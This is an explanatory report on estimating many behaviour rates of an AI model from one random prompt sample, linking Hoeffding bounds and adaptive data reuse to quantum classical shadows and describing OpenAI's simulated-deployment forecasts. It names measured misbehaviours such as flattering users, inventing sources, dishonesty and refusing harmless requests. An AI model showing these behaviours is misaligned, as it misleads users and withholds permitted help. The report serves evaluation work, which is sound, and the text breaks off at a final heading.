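# Estimating many behaviours of an AI model from one random set of prompts

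## One set of responses, many questions

Behavioural evaluation means running an AI model on many prompts and counting how often its responses show some behaviour, such as lying or giving dangerous advice. Running a model costs money and people worry about many behaviours, so evaluators have good reason to collect one set of responses and reuse it to measure many of them. Physicists do something similar with classical shadows, a method for predicting a very large number of properties of a quantum system from one batch of randomized measurements.

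Suppose an evaluator at a chatbot company has picked 10,000 prompts at random from last month's traffic, run a new model once on each and stored the responses. She wants to measure forty behaviours, such as inventing a source, flattering the user or refusing a harmless request, by calculating the share of responses that show each one. She wants to know how far each share could be from the share she would get by running the model on the whole month's traffic, and whether she can trust all forty estimates at once.

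The population she drew from, with each prompt counted as often as it occurs, is the *prompt distribution*. Her 10,000 prompts and their stored responses are the *evaluation sample*. A *grader* is a fixed procedure that reads a response and returns 1 if the response shows a given behaviour and 0 if it does not. It can be a search for a phrase or a person with a checklist, though often it is another language model with written instructions. A *behavioural property* is then the average of the grader's label over the whole prompt distribution:

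$$p = \mathbb{E}\,[\,g(x, y)\,]$$

where $x$ is a random prompt, $y$ is the model's response to it and $g$ is the grader. The average takes in the model's own randomness too, since many models answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. If $p = 0.07$ for flattery, the grader would label 7% of all responses as flattering. The evaluator's estimate of $p$, written $\hat p$, is the share of ones in her sample.

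The grader is part of how a behaviour is defined, so drawing more prompts doesn't correct a bad grader's errors. If a grader mistakes one honest response in twenty for a lie, an honest model will have a measured lying rate close to 5% however many prompts the evaluator draws. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, therefore recommends checking model graders against human judgements on a representative sample. It also recommends keeping full logs of both the tested model and the grader, which evaluators need if they are to answer new questions about the same responses later. The guidance is mainly for capability tests and excludes tests of how a model tends to behave, but both recommendations apply to those tests too.

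### From one question to a million

Take a single question first. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the estimate and the true value lie more than $e$ apart after $N$ independent random prompts:

$$P(|\hat p - p| > e) \le 2\exp(-2e^2N)$$

MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives the general form, for a sum of independent variables that each stay within some interval. Setting every interval to run from 0 to 1 and dividing the sum by $N$ gives the line above. The factor of 2 accounts for estimates that are too high or too low. According to the abstract of the original 1963 paper, reprinted in Hoeffding (1994), *Probability Inequalities for sums of Bounded Random Variables*, the bounds depend only on the endpoints of those intervals. So the evaluator does not need to know $p$ in advance, and the size of the population does not matter. Ten thousand random prompts give the same guarantee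 whether a company has a million conversations a month or a billion.

With $M$ questions there are $M$ chances to miss. The *union bound* is the rule that the chance of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the separate chances. Ng, in *CS229 Lecture notes*, points out that the events need not be independent, and here they certainly are not: all forty graders read the same responses, and a response that one grader labels as a lie is likely to strike another as misleading. The rule holds anyway. Adding up $M$ copies of Hoeffding's bound gives

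$$P(\text{at least one estimate misses by more than } e) \le 2M\exp(-2e^2N)$$

Now choose a failure probability $d$ that is low enough to live with, set the right-hand side equal to it and solve for $N$:

$$N = \frac{\ln(2M/d)}{2e^2}$$

With that many prompts, there is a *simultaneous guarantee* that, with probability at least $1 - d$, all $M$ estimates lie within $e$ of their true values. Ng derives the same formula for the error rates of a set of candidate classifiers. Every step of the proof still holds when questions replace classifiers and "the response shows the behaviour" replaces "the classifier got this example wrong".

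The table below shows how many prompts are needed for an error of two percentage points ($e = 0.02$) and a 5% chance of failure ($d = 0.05$). The last column instead gives the error with 10,000 prompts.

| Questions on the list | Prompts needed for an error of 2 points | Error with 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 4,600 | 1.4 points |
| 40 | about 9,200 | 1.9 points |
| 1,000 | about 13,200 | 2.3 points |
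| 1,000,000 | about 21,900 | 3.0 points |

So the evaluator's sample is big enough for her forty questions, and she could ask 74 before the error passed two points.

The number of prompts needed grows so slowly with the number of questions because each extra prompt multiplies the chance of a miss by a constant factor a little below one. At an error of two points, about 2,900 more prompts make a miss on any one question ten times less likely, which is enough to cover a list ten times as long. Increasing precision takes many more prompts. Halving the error to one point quadruples the sample, to about 53,000 prompts for a thousand questions.

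The same responses can be reused for every question, but each question still requires grading all of them. A thousand questions on 13,200 responses require 13.2 million labels, and this number grows in proportion to the number of questions.

Because the guarantee holds for all forty estimates simultaneously, the evaluator can look through them, pick the most alarming and report it with the same error of 1.9 points. She cannot report it with the error of 1.4 points, which applies only to a single question chosen in advance. *Some Statistical Learning Theory*, a set of course notes, gives the same warning about its bound for a single classifier, which does not apply to a classifier chosen using the data.

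The union bound is cautious. When two graders label nearly the same responses, their failures mostly coincide but the bound counts them twice, so the true probability of error is usually smaller than the bound. Researchers who run many tests often accept a weaker guarantee. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) corrects its primary tests with the Benjamini–Hochberg method and treats the rest as exploratory. The method limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the findings.

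The chance that an estimate is wrong is also easy to confuse with the chance that the model misbehaves. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) applies the union bound to both. It considers an AI agent with a list of obligations, all on one deployment distribution, and an upper limit on how often the agent breaks each. The chance that at least one of these limits is wrong is at most the sum of the chances for each limit, and the chance that a run breaks at least one obligation is at most the sum of the violation rates. With twenty obligations, each broken in at most 0.5% of runs, the agent could still break at least one in 10% of runs. Measuring more obligations takes little extra work, but the total risk can grow in proportion to their number.

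### The conditions behind the formula

The formula applies if the prompts are independent random draws, the questions were chosen without looking at the sample, each property is an average over the distribution the prompts came from, and an error in percentage points is good enough for the purpose.

Each question must be about an average, but that still allows many kinds of question. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) calls such a question a statistical query. The analyst names a function with values between 0 and 1 and asks for its average over an unknown distribution, up to an additive error. Means, correlations and the error rates of classifiers all fit this definition, and so does the average mark from a grader that gives marks between 0 and 1. "What is the worst thing this model would ever write?" does not fit, because the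 answer is a maximum rather than an average.

The distribution is the stricter half of that condition. Prompts drawn from last month's traffic support estimates about that traffic, but estimates for next year, or for people trying to break the model, need further argument. Many evaluations involve no random draw because someone wrote the questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) assumes that a benchmark's questions were drawn at random from a much larger unseen population. The statistics then work, but they depend on that assumption, whereas the chatbot evaluator did draw her prompts from a log.

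*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 publication from NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has wider margins of error because they also account for which questions happened to be included in the test. NIST compared models on GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark, and found that some pairs may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A behavioural property, like generalized accuracy, is defined over the wider universe of prompts.

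### When nothing turns up

An estimate accurate to within two percentage points is informative for a behaviour that appears in 30% of responses but nearly useless for one that appears in 0.1%, since an estimate of zero would also be that close. Evaluators who care about such rare behaviours need an error that is small relative to the rate, which requires far more prompts.

A sample with no cases at all does allow a sharper statement than Hoeffding's. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no case in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Set this to 0.05 and solve. Because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly $-3$, the answer for small $p$ is close to

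$$p = \frac{3}{n}$$

If $n$ trials produce no cases, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about $3/n$. This is called the *rule of three*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to use it when reporting a series of operations with no deaths. They credit the formula to Hanley and state it for samples of more than 30 patients.

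Suppose one of the evaluator's forty behaviours never appears in her 10,000 responses. The rule of three puts its rate at no more than about 0.03%, or one response in 3,300. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin more than forty times as wide, because it must also hold for behaviours that occur half the time. A rate of 0.03% would still mean 3,000 cases a month across ten million monthly conversations. The rule also covers only one question. For a list of a thousand, the union bound replaces the 3 with roughly 10, so the limit for every behaviour that never appeared is about one in a thousand.

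A random sample with no misbehaviour in it cannot distinguish a model that never misbehaves from one that rarely does. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which none of the sampled responses were harmful, so the exact binomial interval for the rate of harmful responses had a lower limit of zero.

### Ten answers to one prompt

The evaluator could also have sent 1,000 prompts to the model ten times each. She would again have 10,000 responses, but not 10,000 independent draws. A model that flatters the author of a bad poem will probably flatter the same author on the next run, so she learns less from a tenth response to the same prompt than from a response to a new one.

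Miller gives the arithmetic. Let $x$ be the probability that the model shows the behaviour on a particular prompt, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of its repeated answers to that prompt. With $n$ prompts and $K$ answers to each, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]/K}{n}$$

More answers per prompt shrink only the second term. The first term comes from the choice of prompts, and only more prompts reduce its effect. In Miller's worked example, $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the two terms are 1/12 and 1/6. Compared with one answer per prompt, two answers cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds.

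In the same example, 10,000 prompts with one answer each would give the evaluator a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 0.5 points. With 1,000 prompts and ten answers each, the standard error would be 1.0 point, the same as with 2,500 independent prompts answered once each. If she pooled all 10,000 of those answers and treated them as independent, she would report 0.5 points, half the correct standard error.

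The same problem arises whenever prompts come in groups, as when a reading test asks many questions about each passage. Miller computed standard errors with and without correcting for the grouping, using real results from Anthropic's models. The corrected standard error was about three times the uncorrected one for DROP, a reading test of this kind, and nearly twice the uncorrected one for MGSM, which puts each maths problem in several languages. For RACE-H it was only a tenth larger, so the size of the correction depends on how similar the answers within a group are. Chat traffic also has groups, because one user may send fifty versions of the same request.

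Two standard methods account for repeated runs of the same prompt. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* gives each prompt its own baseline in the statistical model, so that repeated runs are not counted as separate evidence. A simpler method is to average the labels for each prompt into one score between 0 and 1 and let $N$ be the number of prompts. Hoeffding's inequality applies to these scores as long as the prompts are independent.

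### Questions that come from the answers

*Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) describes the usual setting of statistics as one where the analyst specifies every question before drawing the data. This order is a safeguard, because the proof requires that the data not influence the choice of questions. A *fixed list* is a set of questions that someone chose without looking at the evaluation sample or at any result from it. The evaluator can therefore add a question a year after she stored the responses, provided that nothing in them influenced her choice and that she counts the question in $M$.

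*Adaptive reuse* means choosing a new question, or changing the model, in light of earlier results from the same evaluation sample. For example, an evaluator might read her stored responses, notice that the model keeps praising bad business plans, write a grader for that habit and run it on the same responses. The formula would then no longer apply to her estimate, and Dwork and colleagues show that a single round of adaptive reuse can put an estimate far from the truth. The standard remedy is a *fresh sample* of prompts, drawn from the same distribution, that has not influenced any earlier choice.

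The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends splitting the test items before tuning any prompts or settings: a handful for exploration, typically 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the final run. It counts tuning on the items used for the reported result among the most common and consequential mistakes in drawing out a model's capabilities.

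With classical shadows, a property need not be a plain average over what the experimenter sampled. OpenAI's simulated deployment and an automated audit with dozens of scores test whether the prompts are random draws from the distribution that matters. Questions written after seeing the answers, and benchmarks that people and AI agents reuse for years, test the assumption that the list of questions is fixed in advance. In safety benchmarks cut to a few dozen prompts, the prompts are chosen deliberately rather than at random. An error in percentage points stops being useful for harms too rare for a random sample.

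## Classical shadows in quantum physics, and their counterpart for prompts

The chatbot evaluator can run forty graders over one stored response because reading a response does not change it. In a quantum system, each measurement reveals a little about one copy of the system and makes that copy unusable for most other measurements. Classical shadows still let physicists estimate many properties from one batch of measurements. The size of the batch grows with the logarithm of the number of properties, as the number of prompts did in the evaluator's formula.

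### Why a quantum state is hard to measure

The smallest quantum system is a *qubit*. We can picture its state as an arrow in three-dimensional space with axes X, Y and Z. Physicists measure the qubit along an axis they choose and get +1 or −1, with probabilities that depend on how closely the arrow lines up with that axis. No measurement gives the arrow's direction directly. If the arrow points along Z, a measurement along Z always gives +1, while a measurement along X gives +1 or −1 with equal probability.

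The measurement also turns the arrow to point along the chosen axis, in the direction of the result. A second measurement can then reveal nothing more about where the arrow pointed before, so learning more requires another copy prepared in the same way. Nor can anyone measure X and Z together on one copy, because measuring one destroys the information about the other. Physicists say that such properties do not commute.

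A system of many qubits can also take a very long list of numbers to describe. Three numbers per qubit would be enough if each qubit had its own arrow, but qubits can be entangled, which means that their results are related in ways that separate arrows cannot express. A full description needs an average for every way of choosing X, Y, Z or nothing on each qubit, except nothing on all of them. That is $4^n - 1$ numbers for $n$ qubits. Two qubits need 15 numbers, ten need about a million, and fifty need about $10^{30}$.

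Recovering the full description from measurements is called quantum state tomography, and the number of copies it requires also grows in proportion to $4^n$. *Shadow Tomography of Quantum States* (Aaronson, 2017) reports that the record for full tomography was ten qubits, which required millions of measurements.

### Shadow tomography

Aaronson proposed giving up on a full description of the quantum state. AI evaluators do the same by default, since nobody tries to write down a model's response probabilities for every possible prompt. In *shadow tomography*, physicists have copies of an unknown state and a list of $M$ yes-or-no measurements known in advance. They want to estimate the probability of a yes for every measurement, all to within an error $e$ simultaneously. Steve Flammia suggested the name, which refers to the shadow that the state casts on the listed measurements.

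The two easy solutions are full tomography, which takes on the order of $4^n/e^2$ copies, and using separate copies for each measurement, which takes roughly $M/e^2$. Both are impractical when $M$ and $2^n$ are extremely large. In a 2016 course, Aaronson asked whether a number of copies polynomial in $n$ and $\log M$ might suffice, and researchers disagreed about the likely answer. The 2017 paper proved that it does, with a number of copies that grows as $n(\log M)^4/e^4$, apart from smaller factors.

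The procedure keeps a guess about the state on a classical computer, starting with one that assumes nothing. It searches the list for a measurement that the guess predicts badly, corrects the guess and repeats. After a number of corrections proportional to $n$, no badly predicted measurement remains. Finding the bad predictions without ruining the copies is hard. A measurement does little damage if its result was nearly certain beforehand, but a lot if the state is close to the threshold between two answers, and nobody can rule that out in advance. Aaronson's solution is a gentle search that measures many copies jointly.

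In the summer of 2026 two groups independently removed the dependence on the number of qubits. Jeronimo, Huang and Liu (2026), in *Dimension-Free Polylogarithmic Quantum Shadow Tomography*, and Grewal, Pelecanos and colleagues (2026), in *Pretty good shadow tomography*, proved that a number of copies of order

$$\frac{\log(M)\,\log(M/d)}{e^2}$$

is enough, where $d$ is the failure probability. AI models generated the proofs in the second paper. Both results establish that a suitable measurement exists without providing a practical way to carry it out.

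Grewal and colleagues point out that for ordinary data the number of samples needed is of order $\log(M/d)/e^2$, where the $\log M$ comes from a union bound. This is the same formula as the evaluator's. So when physicists can measure many copies jointly, properties that do not commute increase the number of copies needed by at most one extra factor of $\log M$, and nobody knows whether that factor is necessary. If they must measure one copy at a time, then for the hardest lists of properties they can do little better than use separate copies for each property.

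### One copy at a time

Aaronson's procedure needs a quantum memory that holds all the copies, and exponentially long sequences of operations on them. *Predicting Many Properties of a Quantum System from Very Few Measurements* (Huang, Kueng and Preskill, 2020) avoids both by measuring one copy at a time and choosing the measurements at random. Its protocol also doesn't require knowing the list in advance. The version that is easiest to carry out in a laboratory works as follows.

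1. Prepare a fresh copy and choose X, Y or Z at random for each qubit. Rotate each qubit so that its chosen axis lines up with the one the device can measure.
2. Measure every qubit, which gives +1 or −1 for each.
3. Store the axes and the results on an ordinary computer.
4. Convert this record into a *snapshot*, a rough estimate of the whole state, by reversing the average distortion that random measurement causes.
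5. Repeat with new copies. To estimate a property, calculate it from every snapshot, average the values in batches and take the median of the batch averages.

The set of snapshots is the classical shadow. The fourth step is the least obvious, but for a single qubit it is simple. Each measurement leaves the arrow pointing along one of the three axes. Averaged over many copies, these arrows give one that points in the right direction but is only a third as long as it should be, because each axis gets only a third of the measurements. The snapshot corrects for this by tripling the length:

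$$\hat\rho = 3\,|s\rangle\langle s| - I$$

Here $|s\rangle\langle s|$ is the state after the measurement and $I$ is the identity matrix. Subtracting $I$ keeps the probabilities adding up to one. The snapshot's arrow is three times the normal length, which is impossible for a real qubit, but the snapshot exists only on the computer, and the average of many snapshots is the true state. With several qubits, the snapshot is the product of the one-qubit snapshots.

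Suppose the qubit points along Z, so that the true average of Z is 1. A third of the time the random choice falls on Z, the result is +1 and the snapshot gives an estimate of 3. The rest of the time the record contains no information about Z and the estimate is 0. The mean is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times 3 + \tfrac{2}{3}\times 0 = 1$$

which is correct, although every single estimate is wrong. The same records also serve for X. A third of them come from measurements along X, and these give +3 and −3 equally often, so the mean is 0, which is again correct.

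Now take two qubits that both point along Z, and let the property be the product of their Z results. A record has information about this product only if the random choice was Z for both qubits, which happens one time in nine. The estimate is then 9, and otherwise it is 0. For a product over $k$ qubits, the estimate has magnitude $3^k$ with probability $1/3^k$ and is 0 otherwise.

The last step uses medians because a few too many of these rare, large values can throw off a plain average. With a guarantee based on the variance alone, making the average ten times less likely to fail takes ten times as many measurements. The median of several batch averages is more reliable. If the variance of a single estimate is $\sigma^2$, the average of a batch of $34\sigma^2/e^2$ measurements misses by more than $e$ with probability at most 1/34. The median of $K$ batch averages misses by that much only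 if at least half of them do, which has probability at most $2\exp(-K/2)$. By the union bound, $K = 2\ln(2M/d)$ batches are enough for all $M$ properties.

### The theorem and the shadow norm

Multiplying the number of batches by their size gives the theorem of Huang and colleagues. With probability at least $1-d$, all $M$ estimates lie within $e$ of their true values if the number of measurements is

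$$N = \frac{68\,\ln(2M/d)}{e^2}\times \max_i \|O_i\|^2_{\text{shadow}}$$

where $O_i$ is the $i$-th property, without any constant part that is the same for every state. In short, $N$ is of order $\log M$ times the largest squared shadow norm, divided by $e^2$. The factor of 68 comes from a deliberately simple proof, and Huang and colleagues expect that far fewer measurements are enough in practice. The theorem requires that the results have not influenced the choice of properties.

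The squared *shadow norm* is the average square of the estimate from a single snapshot, for whichever state makes this average largest. *When AI meets quantum information* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2026), a review of research between the two fields, explains it as a measure of how much single-snapshot estimates can fluctuate. For a product over $k$ qubits, the estimate has size $3^k$ with probability $1/3^k$ and is otherwise zero, so its average square is $3^k$. The squared shadow norm is thus 3 for a property of one qubit, 9 for a product over two and 59,049 for a product over ten. For properties of $k$ qubits that are not products, it can be up to $4^k$. None of these values depends on the total number of qubits in the device.

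Articles about classical shadows often say that the method predicts "exponentially many" properties. This means that the number of properties it can predict grows exponentially with the number of measurements, so doubling the measurements more than squares the number of properties. For products over two qubits, with an error of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives about 650,000 measurements for a thousand properties and about 1.07 million for a million properties.

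Some exponentially long lists still require many measurements. A system of 100 qubits has only 44,550 two-qubit products, so a list that grows exponentially with the number of qubits has to include properties that involve many of them. Estimating those properties with random axes takes many measurements. For some of them, Huang and colleagues have another version of the protocol that scrambles all the qubits together with a random circuit, called a random Clifford circuit, before measuring. One such property is fidelity, which is how closely the laboratory's state matches a chosen target state. The factor that multiplies the number of measurements needed for fidelity is at most 3 for any number of qubits, so a modest number of measurements can check the state against exponentially many targets. The drawback is that the circuit needs many operations that link qubits, and these are hard to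 carry out reliably.

Some properties require many copies with either method. The number needed to estimate a product over all $n$ qubits is proportional to $3^n$ with random axes and about $2^n$ with random circuits. For 20 qubits, these factors are about 3.5 billion and a million. Physicists who knew in advance that they wanted only this product would measure it directly, using on the order of $1/e^2$ copies. Huang and colleagues also proved that any fixed set of measurements on single qubits of single copies needs on the order of $3^k\log(M)/e^2$ copies to predict arbitrary properties of $k$ qubits, so a cleverer analysis cannot avoid this growth in general.

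### Tests in simulation and on a real device

Huang and colleagues tested the method on simulated measurements of systems with up to 160 qubits, comparing it mainly with a neural network trained to imitate the measurement results. The network needed measurements in proportion to the number of qubits to check that a device had prepared a particular entangled state, while a classical shadow of constant size was enough. They then simulated a faulty source. The shadow's estimates of fidelity fell with the true value as errors became more frequent, but the network still gave values close to one when the source was producing entirely the wrong state.

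Both methods estimated correlations between pairs of particles well from the same 512,000 measurements, though the network had larger errors on a two-dimensional system and took about 10,000 times as long to process the data. In a test of estimating the entanglement of small groups of qubits from 2,500 measurements, the largest error was 0.052 with classical shadows and 0.24 with a method designed for that purpose.

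Classical shadows did less well against a measurement scheme that other physicists had designed by hand for a single task, estimating the variance of the energy in a model from particle physics. Classical shadows beat that scheme only for systems of more than 50 qubits, and may do worse on small ones. When Huang and colleagues replaced the random axes with a fixed set optimized for the properties this task requires, the fixed set beat every other method they tried, including the random one. Random measurement is most useful when researchers don't yet know which properties they will want to estimate.

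Hu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstration of Robust and Efficient Quantum Property Learning with Shallow Shadows*, describe this advantage as being able to "measure first and ask questions later". They tried a compromise between random axes and full random circuits on 18 qubits of a superconducting processor, with two or four layers of operations linking neighbouring qubits. This needed up to five times fewer samples than random axes for estimating fidelity and products over many qubits. The added layers also bring noise, which biases the estimates. Taking more measurements does not remove this bias, just as using more prompts does not correct a faulty grader. Hu and colleagues estimated the noise in a separate calibration experiment and corrected for it, but the correction made the estimates more variable.

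### Why a plain random sample does not need the quantum method

There seems to be no published use of classical shadows to evaluate AI models, so the analogy below was worked out for this report. The closest precedent is a table in the review by Chen and colleagues that matches concepts in statistical learning with concepts in quantum measurement, such as a data point with the outcome of a single measurement. They call the match approximate because quantum measurements impose constraints that ordinary datasets do not have.

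Those constraints don't apply to the evaluator's 10,000 responses. Every response counts towards every question and every label is 0 or 1, so there is no factor like $3^k$. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound are enough to give the $\log M$ dependence.

Quantum theory cannot improve on this either. Aaronson also proved that, when the state and the measurements are entirely classical, a number of samples of order $\log(M)/e^2$ is the best possible for general lists, unless the number of possible outcomes is small. Classical shadows are surprising because quantum systems allow anything close to the ordinary statistical result.

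### Prompts with random attributes

The counterpart is closer when the evaluator asks how behaviour depends on combinations of circumstances. For example, the model might flatter users more in Spanish, flatter doctors more, or flatter only doctors who write in Spanish. To find out, she needs prompts that vary in features such as language, persona and topic, and only some of them will be relevant to any one combination.

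Researchers usually choose a few attributes and test every combination of their values. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026), which studies how personas and languages affect the cultural values an AI system expresses, combined 25 personas, two languages and 24 survey items into 1,200 prompts. Sending each prompt 30 times produced 36,000 answers for each of eight ways of presenting the persona. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), which repeats classic psychology experiments on AI agents, combined two ways of labelling the task, two kinds of content and three personas, and ran each of the twelve combinations with 20 random seeds.

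Full crossing works because there are few attributes. With 20 attributes at three levels each, the grid would have $3^{20}$ cells, or about 3.5 billion, which is too many for even one prompt per cell.

In a *random factorial prompt set*, the level of every attribute is drawn at random for each prompt, independently and with equal probabilities. One prompt might come from a nurse writing in French about taxes in an angry tone, and so on through all 20 attributes. Such a list can be turned into natural text. *Safe for Whom?* (2025), which tests the safety of advice to different kinds of users, converted 14 facts about a user, such as income and debt, into short first-person clauses. A language model then combined one, three or five of them into an introduction, in five different wordings. This study ranked the facts before choosing which to include, whereas in a random factorial set the choice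 is random.

Suppose the evaluator wants the rate of flattery for every combination of two attributes, such as Spanish and doctor, averaged over the other 18 attributes. There are 190 pairs of attributes and nine combinations of levels for each pair, which makes 1,710 rates. To estimate all of them to within five percentage points, with a 5% chance of failure, she needs about 2,230 prompts per combination, according to the formula for a simultaneous guarantee. Each combination appears in about one prompt in nine, so she needs about nine times as many prompts, or 20,000 in total. The number of prompts with each combination varies by chance, but allowing for this adds only about 40 prompts to the total.

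Testing each combination with its own prompts would take 3.8 million prompts. The random set needs far fewer because each prompt counts towards 190 combinations, one for each pair of attributes.

| Attributes in each combination | Number of combinations | Share of prompts with a given combination | Prompts needed for an error of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 1 in 3 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 1,710 | 1 in 9 | about 20,000 |
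| 3 | 30,780 | 1 in 27 | about 76,000 |
| 4 | 392,445 | 1 in 81 | about 268,000 |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 1 in 3.5 billion | about 18 trillion |

The number of prompts needed depends mainly on how many attributes each combination has. The total number of attributes hardly matters. With 40 attributes instead of 20, estimating all the two-attribute combinations would take about 22,600 prompts. Adding behaviours also takes few extra prompts. Estimating all forty of the evaluator's behaviours in all 1,710 combinations would take about 26,700.

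The reason is the same as for qubits. In the quantum protocol, a record is relevant to a product over $k$ qubits only if all $k$ random axes are the right ones. Here a prompt is relevant only if all $k$ random levels are. Each prompt gives a one-shot estimate of the rate: $3^k$ if it has the combination and the response shows the behaviour, and 0 otherwise. The mean of this estimate is the true rate $p$, and its average square is $3^k p$, which is at most $3^k$. If a model flattered every user who wrote in Spanish, the one-shot estimate for Spanish would be 3 a third of the time and 0 otherwise, exactly as for the qubit that pointed along Z. So $3^k$ plays the part of the squared shadow norm:

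$$N \approx 3^k \times \frac{\ln(2M/d)}{2e^2}$$

If the attributes have different numbers of levels, the product of those numbers replaces $3^k$. Ten languages and five personas give a factor of 50.

| | Classical shadows with random axes | Plain random sample of prompts | Random factorial prompt set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | State of $n$ qubits | Behaviour over a prompt distribution | How behaviour varies with $n$ attributes |
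| Random choice | An axis for each qubit | A prompt | A level for each attribute |
| Stored record | Axes and results | Prompt and response | Levels, prompt and response |
| Property | Average product of the results on $k$ qubits | Rate of a behaviour | Rate of a behaviour at given levels of $k$ attributes |
| Share of records that are relevant | 1 in $3^k$ | All | 1 in $3^k$ |
| Cost factor | $3^k$ | 1 | $3^k$ |

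The cases that require very many random samples also match. An evaluator who cares about one particular combination of all 20 attributes can write prompts with exactly that combination instead of waiting for it to turn up at random. About 740 such prompts would give her its rate to within five percentage points. Writing these prompts is the counterpart of measuring a product over all the qubits directly.

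Because the probabilities are equal, the rates describe a population in which every language and persona is equally common, which is not true of her users. Importance weights can correct for this by counting each response more heavily the more common its combination is in real traffic, but they make the estimates more variable.

### Fixed designs instead of random ones

If the only requirement is that every combination appears, choosing measurements at random takes more of them than necessary. Physicists who want to measure every pair of qubits along every pair of axes face an old problem in combinatorics. *Optimal qudit overlapping tomography and optimal measurement order* (2026) replaces X, Y and Z with 0, 1 and 2, so that a choice of axes for all the qubits becomes a row of a table. The task is then to find a *covering array*, a table in which every pair of columns contains every pair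 of values, with as few rows as possible. For four qubits, nine rows are enough. Covering every combination of axes for every set of three qubits takes at least 27 rows, and *Optimal Overlapping Tomography* (2024) gives sets of exactly 27 for three and four qubits.

The same tables work when the parts have different numbers of levels. *Experimental High-Dimensional Quantum Overlapping Tomography* (2026) used 25 settings to cover all the pairs in a four-part system whose two largest parts had five possible measurements each. This is the minimum, because those two parts alone have 25 combinations of measurements.

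It would be risky for the evaluator to copy these designs by having each row specify the language, persona, topic and tone of a prompt. The statistics of the results on two qubits don't depend on the axes physicists choose for the others, so it does no harm if a pair of axes always appears with the same choices elsewhere. But a model's response to two attributes can depend on the others. In the nine-row table, Spanish and doctor appear together in only one row, with a single topic and a single tone. If the model flatters Spanish-speaking doctors only when they ask about investments, the measured rate depends on whether that row's topic is investments. Random draws avoid this by mixing every combination with all the levels of the other attributes.

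### Predicting the whole grid

Estimating all 3.5 billion cells separately is impossible, but the evaluator might be able to predict them from simpler effects. Suppose the rate of flattery is the sum of a baseline, an effect for each attribute and an adjustment for each pair, with nothing that depends on three or more attributes together. This is a function of degree two. In *Learning low-degree functions from a logarithmic number of random queries*, Eskenazis and Ivanisvili (2021) proved that, for attributes with two levels, the number of random queries needed to learn a function of fixed degree to a fixed accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of attributes. In *Quantum and classical low-degree learning via a dimension-free Remez inequality*, Klein, Slote and colleagues (2023) extended this to attributes with any number of levels and proved a similar result for quantum systems.

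The proof first estimates the size of every effect from the same random sample, as the evaluator would, and uses a union bound to ensure that all the estimates are close at once. Many small errors could still add up to a large one, so the next step sets every effect below a threshold to zero. This loses little, because a function with bounded values cannot have many large effects. The theorem assumes that each query returns the exact value of the function, while the evaluator sees only a label of 0 or 1. The argument still works because the average of these labels is the rate.

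Eskenazis and Ivanisvili also proved that the logarithm is unavoidable when the failure probability must be small. In a small sample, two attributes may happen to agree on every prompt, so it is impossible to tell which one is responsible for the behaviour. Telling the attributes apart takes more prompts when there are more of them.

These theorems show how the required number of prompts grows, but are less useful for choosing a specific number. The new bound contains a large, unspecified constant. An older bound quoted in the paper has explicit constants, but for 20 two-level attributes, effects of at most two attributes and a typical error of five points, it requires about 3 million random prompts, when the grid has only about a million cells. The accuracy is also an average over the grid, so the estimates for a few cells could be badly wrong.

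The assumption about simple effects matters even more. Suppose a model misbehaves only when ten three-level attributes all have particular values. One random prompt in 59,049 has that combination, so a set of 20,000 would probably contain none, and the estimated effects of single attributes and pairs would not reveal the misbehaviour.

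## OpenAI's simulated deployment: one sample of real conversations, twenty behaviours

OpenAI has done much of what the chatbot evaluator plans to do. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, drew a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with an older model and had a new model write the next reply in each. From those replies they forecast how often the new model would show twenty kinds of misbehaviour, and after its release they compared the forecasts with real traffic. The comparison is useful because the formula for a simultaneous guarantee covers only the error from random sampling. Several forecasts missed by far more than that error would explain, so reusing one sample for twenty questions was not the study's main weakness.

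### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps.

1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the drawn message, and discard the rest. The part that remains is the *prefix*.
2. Have the new model write the next reply to each prefix.
3. Run an automated audit over the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
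4. Add any new kinds to the list and freeze a grader for each. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real traffic and compare the rates.

Each prefix serves as a prompt, so the prompt distribution is that of recent traffic. GPT-5 Thinking, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, graded the results using separate instructions for each category. It labelled only the last reply. For dishonesty and similar faults, it also read the new model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning that model writes out before answering.

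Measuring a newly found behaviour on the same replies that revealed it would be adaptive reuse. The main forecasts avoid this because Williams and colleagues settled on their twenty categories before the release.

The simulation stops after one reply, whereas real users react to the model's replies and steer the conversation. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not noticeably improve the estimates.

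### Four deployments and three predictions

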